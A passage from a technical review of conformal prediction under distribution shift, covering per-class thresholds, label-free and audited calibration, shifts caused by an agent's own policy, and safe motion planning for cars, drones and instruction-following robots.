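| Actions, new people (60) | 88.1% → 88.1% | 73.5% → 81.0% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| Actions, new camera angles (60) | 92.4% → 92.8% | 82.6% → 89.7% | 80.3% → 87.5% | 4.17 → 5.21 |
| Actions, new camera system (5) | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
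| Photographs with added noise (100) | 83.8% → 82.4% | 56.4% → 70.6% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.56 → 3.61 |
| Clip art to photographs (65) | 98.1% → 97.4% | 81.5% → 89.3% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| Sketches to photographs (345) | 97.2% → 94.5% | 86.9% → 78.0% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

With the new camera system, average coverage fell to 50%, and the prediction sets for the worst class never contained the true label. In both shifts from drawings to photographs, average coverage with a shared threshold stayed well above 90%, but coverage for the worst class fell to 19% and 46%. The worst-class figures are partly due to chance because each is the lowest of many estimates. But they are averages over ten random splits of the data, and chance alone would rarely put a class so far below 90%.

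Separate thresholds helped a lot when the shift was from clip art to photographs, but they doubled the size of the sets. They made almost no difference with the new camera system. For sketches, they improved the worst class but lowered coverage in the weakest tenth of classes and nearly tripled the size of the sets. According to Han and colleagues, a developer could not have predicted these outcomes from the source thresholds alone.

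A wrong assumption can also make a correction worse than no correction. In simulations where only the class frequencies changed, a single shared threshold with no correction gave average coverage of about 88% to 89% for the worst class. Importance weights designed for covariate shift lowered this to between 80% and 87%, while using a separate threshold for each class kept it at about 89%.

### The price of target labels

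Labeled examples from the target distribution remove the need for an assumption about the shift, because the calibration examples then come from the distribution in which the car drives. For average coverage at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the binomial rule needs only 29 such examples, whatever the shift.

Guaranteeing coverage for every class takes many more labelled examples. Han and colleagues apply the binomial rule to each class and divide the permitted chance of failure, δ = 0.05, among the classes. They reserve half of δ for a bound on how overcautious the thresholds can be, so with 60 classes, each one gets 0.05/120. A finite threshold then requires 0.9ᵐ ≤ 0.05/120, so each class needs at least m = 74 labelled examples, or 4,440 in total. If a class has fewer, the method adds it to every set. The guarantee still holds, but the class's presence in a set gives the planner no information.

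These numbers are only enough to make the thresholds finite. Finding every threshold to within ε of its ideal value takes a total number of labels proportional to K log K / ε², where K is the number of classes. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many labels. The factor K comes from each class having its own threshold, and log K from the need for all the thresholds to be accurate at once. Han and colleagues proved that this many labels, up to a constant factor, is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary if the developer fixes the number of labels per class in advance and the scores are not too sparse near the thresholds.

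Small samples also give large sets. In the test with new people, the PAC sets were 4.4 times as large as sets from ordinary conformal calibration on the same labels when there were 79 labels per class, and 2.25 times as large when there were 149. With ordinary calibration, a few target labels can do worse than many source labels. With 19 target labels per class, average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes was 75.7%, compared with 79.3% for separate thresholds based on about 334 source labels per class. Target labels did better only when there were at least about 42 per class.

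Rare classes also increase the number of labels needed, because a developer usually can't select images by class before someone has labelled them. If a class makes up 0.5% of the images, finding 74 examples takes about 14,800 labels on average. In one simulation with 345 classes, the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. The developer collected enough labels overall to fill every class's quota, but on average 59% of the classes still had too few for a finite threshold.

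### Adapting without target labels

Defenders of label-free methods can reply that real shifts are rarely as unhelpful as the one with the foggy shapes. *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the scores according to the model's uncertainty on unlabelled target inputs. It reports consistent improvements over earlier methods on several large datasets, and results nearly as good as those of methods that use target labels. The adjustment works if the model becomes less certain where it makes more errors, so it would work poorly for the satellite encoders whose confidence hardly fell under cloud.

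Another approach calibrates on the model's own predictions for the target, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, assume that the class frequencies stay the same and that the images within each class move by at most a fixed distance. Coverage is then at least

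1 − α − (loss on the source) − (sensitivity of the score × average movement).

The loss is at least as large as the classifier's error rate. With an 80% coverage target, a loss of 0.05 and a movement term of 0.10, the guarantee is only 65%. Plain pseudo-labels also do badly in practice, because the predicted label always has the lowest score. The thresholds are then so low that each set contains at most one label, so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy.

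Siahkali and colleagues therefore replace the pseudo-label with a random label when the model is uncertain, which raises the threshold. They use source data to choose the uncertainty cutoff. Their tests changed the appearance of images and added noise, with a coverage target of 80%. The table shows coverage and, after the slash, the average number of labels per set. ECP is one of the two methods from Kasa and colleagues, and the last column shows what calibration with target labels would achieve.

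| Images and noise level | Source labels only | Pseudo-labels with random labels | ECP | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2.0 | 23.9% / 0.41 | 52.5% / 2.27 | 61.7% / 3.11 | 80.3% / 5.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5% / 0.86 | 90.9% / 3.84 | 60.5% / 1.18 | 79.8% / 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0% / 0.83 | 78.4% / 4.84 | 38.6% / 1.24 | 80.0% / 5.06 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4% / 4.52 | 93.1% / 15.23 | 94.8% / 17.30 | 79.6% / 5.76 |
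| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56.0% / 5.01 | 86.1% / 24.56 | 84.2% / 20.47 | 79.7% / 17.05 |

Both methods raised coverage in every row, so unlabelled data helped. But both fell well short of 80% on the noisiest digits and returned sets nearly three times as large as necessary on CIFAR-100 with mild noise. Without target labels, a developer would not know whether the sets were too small or too large.

Correia and Louizos (2025) try to assume less about the shift in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. The developer doesn't know the true label of a target image but can calculate the score of every possible label. If the scores are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.95, the true label's score is one of these three. Taking the lowest score for every image gives one distribution and taking the highest gives another, and the distribution of the true labels' scores must lie between them. Correia and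 Louizos use these two distributions to bound the loss of coverage, then weight the calibration examples to make this bound as small as possible.

The limits hold under any shift but are often far apart, so Correia and Louizos suggest a closer pair. One limit uses labels drawn at random, as if the model's predictions carried no information, and the other uses labels drawn from the model's own probabilities, as if these were exactly right. In their tests, the true scores mostly lay between these limits, but they acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed, since a model that gives high probability to wrong labels can do worse than random guessing.

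The bound that Correia and Louizos minimise is also an average over all coverage levels from 0% to 100%. An average loss of two percentage points could mean a loss of 20 points at a tenth of the levels, including the one the developer needs. They also derive bounds for a single level, but found them less effective for choosing the weights.

Han and colleagues accept that label-free methods can work well on many shifts. Their theorem means only that no such method can find the right threshold for every class under every joint shift.

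### Audits with a small labelled sample

A few hundred target labels may be too few to retrain a large model or calibrate every class, but they can show where the old model fails. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) splits a labelled target sample in two, using the first part to train a small "audit" model that predicts whether the old model's answer is right, and the second to calibrate the prediction sets.

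With two possible labels, the audit model's output converts directly into new probabilities. If the old model predicts "tumour" and the audit model gives that prediction a 70% chance of being right, "tumour" gets 70% and "no tumour" gets 30%. Ordinary conformal calibration on the second part then guarantees average coverage in the target. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the target differs from the source, and it holds even if the audit model is poor.

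Zhou and colleagues tested the method on images of tissue, with 90% from the hospital where the old model was trained and 10% from another hospital. They used 200 to 2,000 labelled images from this mixture. Every method they compared reached 90% average coverage, but ordinary conformal sets fell short on images where the old model was unreliable. The audited sets had better coverage on those images and were about the same size overall as the ordinary sets. Retraining the model on the same labels led to unnecessarily large sets. The results were similar for everyday photographs when a tenth of them had severely altered contrast.

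A second version of the method also guarantees coverage within groups that the audit model forms, such as images on which it estimates that the old model has at most a 70% chance of being right. But the audit model may put images in the wrong group. For the images that truly belong in a group, the guaranteed coverage falls by up to (1+α) times the share of all images that are misplaced, divided by the share that truly belong in the group. If 10% of images truly belong in the group, the audit model misplaces 2% of all images and α = 0.1, the loss is up to 1.1 × 0.02/0.1, or 22 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed coverage for that group from 90% to 68%.

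Zhou and colleagues consider this dependence on the audit model their main limitation, especially when labels are scarce and the method must split them between training and calibration. The labelled sample must also be exchangeable with later images. Labels from the car's first week of night deliveries support a guarantee for the second week only if the nights in both weeks are alike. An operator can keep labelling a random sample of new images and repeat the audit, but must assume that conditions don't change much between audits.

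## Does the guarantee hold when the agent's own behaviour causes the shift?

A policy-induced shift occurs when a change in an agent's own behaviour changes the conditions it operates in. This can happen when a developer acts on an audit. If the audit shows that a car's prediction sets are too small, the developer enlarges them, the car drives more cautiously, and the people around it adjust. The calibration data then describe how people behaved around the old version of the car. A change in the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, can also take it to new places. For example, a delivery robot that starts to avoid crowds will spend more time in narrow side streets.

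Online correction keeps its guarantee under such a shift because the proof holds even if an adversary chooses the data, but the guarantee covers only an average over time. A guarantee for the next version of the car has to use other information, such as how the new policy differs from the old one. The developer chooses the new policy and so knows this difference exactly.

### A car that yields and pedestrians who notice

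Suppose a developer calibrates on recordings of human drivers, and 90% of the errors in pedestrians' forecast positions are below 80 centimetres. The developer's autonomous car therefore avoids a disc with a radius of 80 centimetres around each forecast position, which makes it yield more often than human drivers do. Pedestrians notice and step out more often, which the forecasting model was not trained to predict. The radius that covers 90% of the errors is now 90 centimetres. If all errors up to some maximum are equally likely, the 80-centimetre discs miss the pedestrian's actual position 20% of the time.

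The developer recalibrates and sets the radius to 90 centimetres. The car now yields more, pedestrians become bolder, and the discs need a radius of 95. If every extra centimetre of radius adds half a centimetre to the radius that the car needs, repeated recalibration gives 80, 90, 95, 97.5 and so on, approaching 100, the only value at which the radius in use equals the radius needed. Each earlier radius is correct for the car that collected the data but becomes too small once the car uses it, because the car then yields more.

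This loop settles because the pedestrians' reaction is weaker than the change that causes it. If every extra centimetre added another 1.2 centimetres instead, the radius would go from 80 to 90, 102 and 116.4, and keep growing until the car could no longer move.

Calibration can even make a safe system unsafe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a point moves along a line and must stay above zero. The controller's model has the direction of every push backwards. The original controller always pushes gently in the direction the model treats as down, so the point rises and stays safe. From these runs, the developer calculates a bound on the model's error that holds 90% of the time, and builds it into a new controller as a safety margin. To keep this margin, the new controller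 pushes in the direction the model treats as up. In every run, the point then falls below zero and the model's error exceeds the bound.

### Feedback covariate shift

Some shifts caused by an agent's policy change which inputs the agent encounters but not how outcomes depend on those inputs. Suppose a laboratory measures some variants of a protein, trains a model on the results and uses the model to pick the next variant. Using the model makes the laboratory more likely to pick some variants, but it doesn't change any variant's properties. This is covariate shift, except that the target distribution depends on the data already collected. Clara Fannjiang and colleagues named it feedback covariate shift in 2022 and extended weighted conformal prediction to handle one round of it.

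Weighted conformal prediction computes how likely each of the n+1 examples is to be the new one. With feedback, if example i had been the new one, the agent would have learned from the other n examples and might have chosen differently. The weight of example i is therefore the probability that an agent trained on the other n would pick it, divided by its probability under the original policy. If the original policy picks an example with probability 1% and the retrained agent would pick it with probability 4%, its weight is 4.

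After several rounds, each choice depends on all the earlier ones, so the order of the data matters. In 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues extended the weights to any number of rounds. To weight example i, they calculate how likely the agent's successive policies were to produce the data in each order that puts i last, then add up the results. With 11 examples, there are 3.6 million such orders for each one, so practical versions use approximations.

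These weights give valid prediction sets for a policy that is already fixed, but using the sets to choose the policy breaks the guarantee. Suppose 20 candidate policies each break a rule 12% of the time, the limit is 10%, and the developer estimates each rate from 100 examples. Each policy has about a one in three chance of appearing to meet the limit. If the estimates are independent, at least one policy almost certainly will. A developer who picks the least cautious policy that appears to meet the limit is therefore likely to pick one whose estimated rate is too low.

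### Conformal policy control

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. The probability that each candidate policy takes a given action is known exactly, even though the world's response to that action is not. The weights for a shift from one policy to another can therefore be calculated, whereas a developer who reweights for a change in the environment has to estimate them.

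The method needs a safe policy, whose average loss is at most α, and an optimised policy that nobody has tested. The loss can be any bounded measure of harm, such as 1 for breaking a rule and 0 otherwise. The method combines the two policies by limiting the probability of each action a in context x to β times its probability under the safe policy:

new probability ∝ min(optimised(a|x), β · safe(a|x)).

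Suppose a car at a crossing can wait, creep forward or go. The safe policy chooses these 80%, 18% and 2% of the time, and the optimised policy 20%, 30% and 50%. With β = 5, only "go" exceeds its limit, which is 5 × 2% = 10%, so its share drops from 50% to 10%. The shares now add up to 60%, so the method rescales them to 100%. The last column of the table assumes somebody else has to brake hard after 1% of waits, 5% of creeps and 30% of goes.

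| β | Wait | Creep | Go | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the safe policy) | 80% | 18% | 2% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 7.8% |
| 8.25 | 30% | 45% | 25% | 10.0% |
| 25 or more (the optimised policy) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 16.7% |

If the limit is 10%, the best choice is β = 8.25. The developer doesn't know the braking rates, however, and has only a record of what happened under the safe policy. The method therefore works as follows:

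1. Start with a β so small that the clipped policy equals the safe one.
2. Weight each recorded loss by the action's probability under the clipped policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the record.
3. Take the weighted average, and include the next, unseen example as if it had the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight.
4. Raise β in small steps, and stop before this average exceeds α.

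The search starts at the safe end because the estimated risk can rise above α and then fall again as β grows. A β is acceptable only if every smaller β also passes.

The record may contain few examples of the actions that matter most. With β = 5, almost two-thirds of the expected hard braking follows "go", which the safe policy chooses only about 20 times in 1,000 crossings.

The car can use rejection sampling to draw actions from the clipped policy. With β = 5, it draws an action from the optimised policy, accepts every "wait" and "creep" but only one "go" in five, and draws again after a rejection. This avoids the rescaling step, which is impractical for models that write text or protein sequences because they have too many possible outputs.

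### The guarantee and its stability term

If the weights are exact, the average loss of the deployed policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β depends on single examples. To define ε, calculate β with one example left out, then with a different one left out, and take the average relative difference. With α = 0.1 and B = 1, an ε of 0.02 gives a bound of 11.8%, and an ε of 0.1 gives 19%. The theorem doesn't say how large ε is, and it will tend to be larger when a few heavily weighted examples determine β.

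The proof also requires the policy to change smoothly with β, which clipping ensures. Raising β by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1% in relative terms, however the environment responds. Prinster and colleagues point out that this condition on the policy is easier to verify than smoothness in an unknown environment.

The guarantee holds on average over contexts and calibration records, so it isn't a PAC guarantee. An unlucky calibration record can produce a β that is too high. Prinster and colleagues consider an average guarantee the natural one for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, though it is less informative about a single decision.

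### Tests on medical answers, data selection and sequence design

The first experiment tested the generalised risk control behind the method, without clipping policies. The task was to remove doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, so that at most a chosen share of the remaining claims were false. A stricter confidence threshold doesn't always lower this share. If an answer contains one confident false claim and two less confident true ones, a stricter threshold can remove the true claims and leave only the false one. Over 25 random splits of the data, the new method kept the average share of false claims within every limit tested. It also kept at least as many true claims as the two alternatives, and often many more.

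In the second experiment, which did use clipping, a model selected its own training examples from three datasets, about a robot arm, wing noise and healthcare use. It favoured examples where its predictions were uncertain, but an artificial rule made many of these off limits. Conformal policy control kept violations at the permitted 20% while the model's test error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without control, perhaps because the model wasted fewer selections.

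In the third, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial task that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the task's rules. Clipping kept the share of rule-breaking proposals near the chosen limit. When that limit was above 60%, the best results were slightly better than without control. A wasted proposal does little harm in this task, but a 60% limit would be useless for a car, so the result doesn't show that strict safety limits improve performance.

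### Conditions for policy control

Conformal policy control needs a safe policy to start from. Any existing policy will do if its risk is at most α. A developer who knows little about that risk can set α higher, but this weakens the guarantee. The safe policy and the optimised one must also be able to take the same actions. If the optimised policy never takes some of the safe policy's actions, the paper suggests mixing a little of the safe policy into it.

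The experiments used approximate weights. The algorithm treats all the earlier policies as one mixture and estimates the largest possible weight from a sample, while the theorem assumes exact values for both. The good results are evidence that the approximations worked on these tasks, but the theorem doesn't cover approximate weights.

The contexts must also stay the same. If pedestrians learn over several weeks that the car yields, they will behave differently at the kerb before the car acts. The weights don't correct for this change, only for changes in the car's actions. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such changes with conformal martingales, the betting method from their earlier work, and recalibrating when necessary.

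### Recalibrating until the others settle

Many robot planners calculate a single best action instead of drawing one at random. After even a small update, the new action may have probability 1 under the new policy and 0 under the old one, which makes its weight infinite. Roboticists have therefore looked for other ways to handle shift caused by the robot's own behaviour. Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, built a planner that detects vehicles whose behaviour departs from the training data. It estimates the size of the shift while driving and uses a worst-case KL bound to enlarge the prediction sets for those vehicles.

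In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) instead recalibrate repeatedly, as the developer did with the pedestrians. In each round, the robot drives with its current safety margins, records how the others react and calculates new margins. It then adjusts its margins only most of the way to the new values, because smaller steps make the process more stable.

By their theorem, the process converges if the reaction is weaker than the change that causes it. More precisely, one constant limits how much the margins change when the others' behaviour changes, a second limits how much behaviour changes when the margins change, and their product must be below 1. Once the process converges, the calibration data match the behaviour that follows, so a PAC guarantee applies, but the theorem gives no guarantee for earlier rounds.

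The first of these constants may not exist. Binny and Dixit measure changes in behaviour by the average distance outcomes move. Suppose 90% of the forecast errors are 80 centimetres and the rest are 2 metres. If one error in a thousand grows from 80 centimetres to 2 metres, outcomes move by only about a millimetre on average, but the radius needed for 90% coverage jumps to 2 metres.

In simulations, the team compared methods using the same total number of calibration runs for each. A "miss" is a prediction whose margin didn't contain the other vehicle's true position.

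| Vehicles and permitted miss rate | Method | Collisions | Misses | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, 15% | No margins | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| | Calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| | Recalibrated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| | Recalibrated, with a retrained model | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| Three, 10% | No margins | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| | Calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
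| | Recalibrated | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| | Recalibrated, with a retrained model | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, sometimes causing a deadlock, and far too optimistic with three. The loop can therefore push the error in either direction. With three vehicles, recalibration without retraining slightly exceeded the permitted miss rate. When Binny and Dixit ran it for more rounds, the margins started to change again, which suggests that their condition for convergence didn't hold there.

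### A margin for the next update

A car on public roads needs a guarantee in every round, including those before convergence. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, get one by adding a margin for the reaction to the coming update. They assume a constant κ such that changing the radius by one centimetre changes the forecasting error in any run by at most κ centimetres. If q is the radius that the latest data call for, the next radius r must satisfy

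r ≥ q + κ · |r − old radius|.

The radius appears on both sides because a larger radius causes a larger reaction. If κ is below 1, a simple formula gives the smallest solution. In the invented example, κ is 0.5, the old radius is 80 and the new data require 90, so r = 90 + 0.5 × (r − 80), which gives r = 100. The developer reaches the right radius in one step instead of through a series of increases.

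This is a PAC guarantee. With probability at least 1−δ over the runs recorded in one round, the next version of the car keeps its required distance throughout a run with probability at least 1−α. The first round needs a radius that is already safe, so the developer starts with a very large one. The paper chooses q with a simpler formula than the binomial rule. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 runs, that formula leaves 61 runs outside the radius, while the binomial rule would allow 84.

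Each update also adds another chance that the data are misleading. After 20 updates with δ = 0.05, the permitted failure probabilities add up to 100%. To be 95% confident in all 20 rounds, a developer would need δ = 0.0025 in each.

The team tested the method on a simulated pedestrian who moves away from the car, a reaction that the forecasting model ignores. Smaller discs let the car pass closer, which makes the errors larger. When the team recalibrated without the extra margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the discs' radius had settled. With the margin, coverage stayed at the required 90% as the radius shrank.

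A second test, with one drone flying among five others, is less informative about the method. The required radius fell from 8 metres to about 1, but none of the methods caused a collision, because the other drones had learned to avoid the drone being tested. The team also used the largest of five separately calibrated radii. In theory this guarantees 90% coverage for each drone, but only 50% for all five at once.

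### Teams of robots

In a team, every robot's update can affect the others. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams with several classes of robot, such as ground vehicles and drones. Errors within a mission are related, so each mission supplies only one score per class, and 300 missions count as 300 examples per class however many robots take part. If five robots track a target and one of them may fail, the score is the fourth smallest of their five errors.

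The new margin for each class must be at least the calibrated score plus κ times the change in all the margins. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration missions, the next mission then meets the class's requirement with probability at least 1−α. If no margins satisfy the condition, the team returns to its original cautious margins, which the developer must already know to be safe.

The paper reports simulations of three tasks with a coverage target of 90%. When six drones shared a load, coverage was 99.9% for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones. In the other two tasks, keeping formation around obstacles and tracking a target, coverage stayed above 90% for both drones and ground vehicles. Without the allowance for the team's own reaction (κ = 0), coverage fell below 90% in both of these tasks, and there were more collisions in the formation task.

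A large κ slows progress. Cherenson and Panagou use κ = 9.4 for the ground vehicles in the formation task, so one update can close less than a tenth of the gap between the current margin and the one the data require. If the data require a larger margin than the current one and κ is 1 or more, no solution exists, and the team has to return to its original margins.

### Where κ comes from

All these margins depend on κ, which combines two effects. The first is how much the robot's actions change when its margin changes, which the developer can often calculate from the planner. The second is how much everything else changes in response to those actions. For a pedestrian, bounding the second effect requires assuming a limit on how they react, although the method otherwise treats their behaviour as unknown.

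For the load-sharing drones, Cherenson and Panagou derive κ from the controller's settings and from limits on the unknown forces. In paired simulations, the scores always changed by less than this value allowed. The paper only states the values for the other two tasks. The drone test in the 2025 paper also uses a stated value, 0.6. That is low enough for the guarantee in each round but too high for the paper's convergence theorem, which requires κ below 1/3.

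A κ calculated from general limits on the dynamics can be too large to be useful. In the 2026 paper on controllers, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show that their constant grows exponentially with the length of a run. If the difference between two runs can double every second, a difference of one centimetre can grow to 32 centimetres after five seconds and about 10 metres after ten. They suggest estimating the constant from data instead. If the estimate is too low with probability at most δ_β, the guarantee's confidence falls from 1−δ to 1−δ−δ_β.

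People may not have a finite κ. A pedestrian who is deciding whether to cross may step out if the car slows slightly and stay on the kerb if it doesn't, so a tiny change in the car's speed can change the pedestrian's position by metres. Checking κ directly would also require showing the same pedestrian two versions of the car at the same moment. A simulator can do this by replaying a run with the same random numbers, but that only gives κ for the simulated pedestrian.

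## Does covering the prediction make the action safe?

A limit on how much people react to the car would help keep its prediction sets reliable as its behaviour changes. A prediction set describes where a pedestrian may go, but the car still has to choose how to steer and brake. The simplest rule is to keep clear of every position in the set. If the sets contain the pedestrian's whole path with 95% probability, a car that follows this rule avoids a collision with at least 95% probability, provided it can always find a path that obeys the rule.

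### From a prediction set to a driving constraint

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, build the rule into model predictive control, the repeated planning that SODA-MPC also uses. The planner looks for the cheapest path on which, at every future step it considers,

distance to the forecast position ≥ required clearance + radius of the disc.

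Suppose the required clearance is 50 centimetres and the disc has a radius of 80 centimetres. The planned path then stays at least 130 centimetres from the forecast position. A pedestrian inside the disc is at most 80 centimetres from that position, so the car is at least 50 centimetres from the pedestrian.

A car that plans once and then drives the whole path relies on every disc, and the distant discs are large. A car that replans at each step relies only on the discs for one step ahead, because it reaches each position by a plan that avoided the newest disc. The later discs still help keep it out of places with no safe next move. In a simulation with three pedestrians, replanning reduced the average penalty for a run, which depended on the car's speed, from 414 to 367.

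The theorem for the replanning car assumes that the pedestrians' behaviour doesn't depend on the car, and that the planner finds a permitted path at every step. Lindemann and colleagues consider the first assumption roughly true for a car that drives conservatively.

They also tested the planner in CARLA, a driving simulator, at a junction with four pedestrians. The car broke the safety distance in one of 100 runs, within the limit of five. By the binomial rule, this gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 4.7%. But the test departed from the theorem in several ways. For example, the planner could relax the constraint when it had no permitted path. Each run also had 60 steps, but they sized the discs for 30 because they had few calibration paths. By the theorem's reasoning, discs of that size guarantee only 90% over 60 steps.

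### Coverage for a whole path

Every step adds another chance of a miss, and the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the miss probabilities at each step. To cover all the steps of a 20-step path at once with 95% probability, a developer can therefore allow a miss rate of 0.05/20 = 0.25% at each step. With n recorded paths, a conformal threshold at that level is finite only if n + 1 is at least 1/0.0025 = 400, so the developer needs at least 399 paths.

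Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, give each path a single score instead. They divide the forecasting error at each step by a scale for that step, and take the largest result. The radius of each step's disc is the threshold times that step's scale, so if a new path's score is below the threshold, all 20 of its errors are within their limits. The developer can therefore calibrate at 5% with only 19 paths. A PAC guarantee with δ = 0.05 needs at least 59 paths with a single score, compared with about 2,400 if the developer splits both α and δ over the steps.

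Splitting the error makes the discs only slightly larger than necessary if misses at different steps are independent, since the chance that all 20 discs cover the pedestrian is then 0.9975²⁰, or 95.1%. But a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly is likely to be outside several discs in a row, and the sum of the miss rates counts that pedestrian several times. In the extreme case, the same 5% of paths miss at every step, so each disc needs to cover only 95% of positions instead of 99.75%. If the errors follow a normal distribution along a line, splitting then makes the intervals 54% wider than necessary.

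In 100 trials with simulated pedestrians and a 95% coverage target, whole-path scores gave 95.6% coverage and splitting gave 99.5%. With forecasts of a fighter jet's altitude, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. The whole-path sets were smaller in both tests, especially in the pedestrian test, where the forecasts had more very large errors.

The savings depend on well-chosen scales. Suppose forecasts are off by up to 10 centimetres at the first step and 2 metres at the last. With equal scales, the last step determines the threshold, so the first disc is about 20 times too wide. Cleaveland and colleagues choose the scales by optimisation on separate paths, because using the calibration paths would break exchangeability. They used 50 of the 646 paths for this in the pedestrian test. In the jet test, using 400 of 1,000 paths for the scales instead of 100 made the sets slightly smaller. But it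 left fewer paths for the threshold, and the standard deviation of coverage rose from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

### An online planner that sometimes finds no plan

All these discs come from old recordings. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses adaptive conformal inference (ACI) to resize them while the robot moves, so they can also respond to changes that the robot itself causes. A forecast for six steps ahead can't be checked until six steps later, so the method updates each radius with the errors of forecasts whose outcomes have already occurred. The theorem covers only one-step-ahead forecasts. It guarantees that the time-averaged probability of keeping a safe distance approaches at least 1−α, again assuming that the planner always finds a permitted path.

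In the tests, a simulated drone had to dodge a frisbee. The team ran 1,000 simulations for each permitted miss rate and compared three ways of sizing the sets. Each cell gives the result for a permitted miss rate of 2.5%, then for 5%.

| Method | Runs in which the planner had a path | Frisbee avoided in those runs | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online conformal | 83.8% / 80.9% | 99.2% / 100% | 2.91 / 2.74 |
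| Resampling of past errors | 87.4% / 90.3% | 100% / 100% | 14.2 / 4.97 |
| Kalman filter, assuming normal errors | 97.1% / 97.6% | 100% / 100% | 5.27 / 4.25 |

The online sets let the drone pass closer to the frisbee, which Dixit and colleagues count as a success because the drone makes smaller detours. But the planner failed to find a permitted path in 16% and 19% of runs, compared with about 3% with the Kalman filter. The theorem doesn't apply to those runs, although they don't necessarily end in a crash. Dixit and colleagues attribute the failures to sudden jumps in the size of the sets when the step size is too large, and they suggest adding a backup controller.

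### Generated data for a changed environment

*When Environments Shift* aims to guarantee safety for a whole run, not on average over time. The paper assumes that the robot can measure something that indicates how the environment has changed, such as traffic density. The method has four steps:

1. Before use, train a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to produce forecasting errors typical of each value of this measurement.
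2. In use, take the measurement and generate several hundred errors for the current value.
3. Calibrate on the generated errors, with one score for the whole run, and enlarge the sets by an allowance for the difference between generated and real errors.
4. Plan a path that avoids the enlarged sets, and repeat as the robot moves.

If the true difference is within the allowance and the planner always finds a path, the robot stays safe throughout the run with probability at least 1−α. The generated data make the worst-case approach more practical because the allowance only has to cover the generator's errors instead of the whole change in the environment.

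The tests simulated a car that had to pass two other moving agents in a two-lane corridor. In the original data, these agents stayed in their lanes. In ten new environments, they moved slightly faster and headed for points near the middle of the corridor or across it. The measurement was their average sideways speed over a short initial period. The diffusion model learned from five of the new environments and was tested on the other five to see whether it could handle values in between.

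With sets from the original data, a car that planned only once collided often. Sets from generated data without an allowance still led to some collisions. Replanning prevented many of these collisions, even where coverage was poor. With the allowance, calculated in either of two ways, the car was almost always safe and coverage met the 90% target in all ten environments.

These results cover one simulated corridor and one kind of shift. The allowance required some data from the new conditions or similar ones. Generating the errors raised the computing time per step from 42 milliseconds to as much as half a second, which is longer than the simulation's time step of an eighth of a second. A real car that planned at that pace could fall behind. The paper leaves shifts caused by the car's own behaviour to future work.

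### Robots that ask for help

A robot that follows spoken or written instructions often chooses among a few actions instead of planning around discs. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, present KnowNo, which uses a prediction set to decide when such a robot should ask a person. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

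1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right. Its probability for each letter is the confidence in that action.
3. The prediction set contains every option whose confidence is above a calibrated threshold.
4. If the set has one option, the robot carries it out. If it has more, the robot asks the person to choose.

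The guarantee is PAC and uses 400 calibration examples with δ = 0.01. At α = 0.15, the binomial rule would leave about 43 of these examples outside their sets, compared with 59 for an ordinary conformal threshold. If people answer correctly and the robot can carry out every action, the robot fails only when the set omits the right option, so it completes at least a fraction 1−α of its tasks.

A multi-step task's score is the model's lowest confidence in the correct action at any step. One threshold then covers the whole sequence, just as a whole-path score covers every disc. Calibrating on whole sequences also accounts for the influence of earlier actions on later ones, because the calibration sequences assume that every earlier action was correct, which is also true in use until the first miss.

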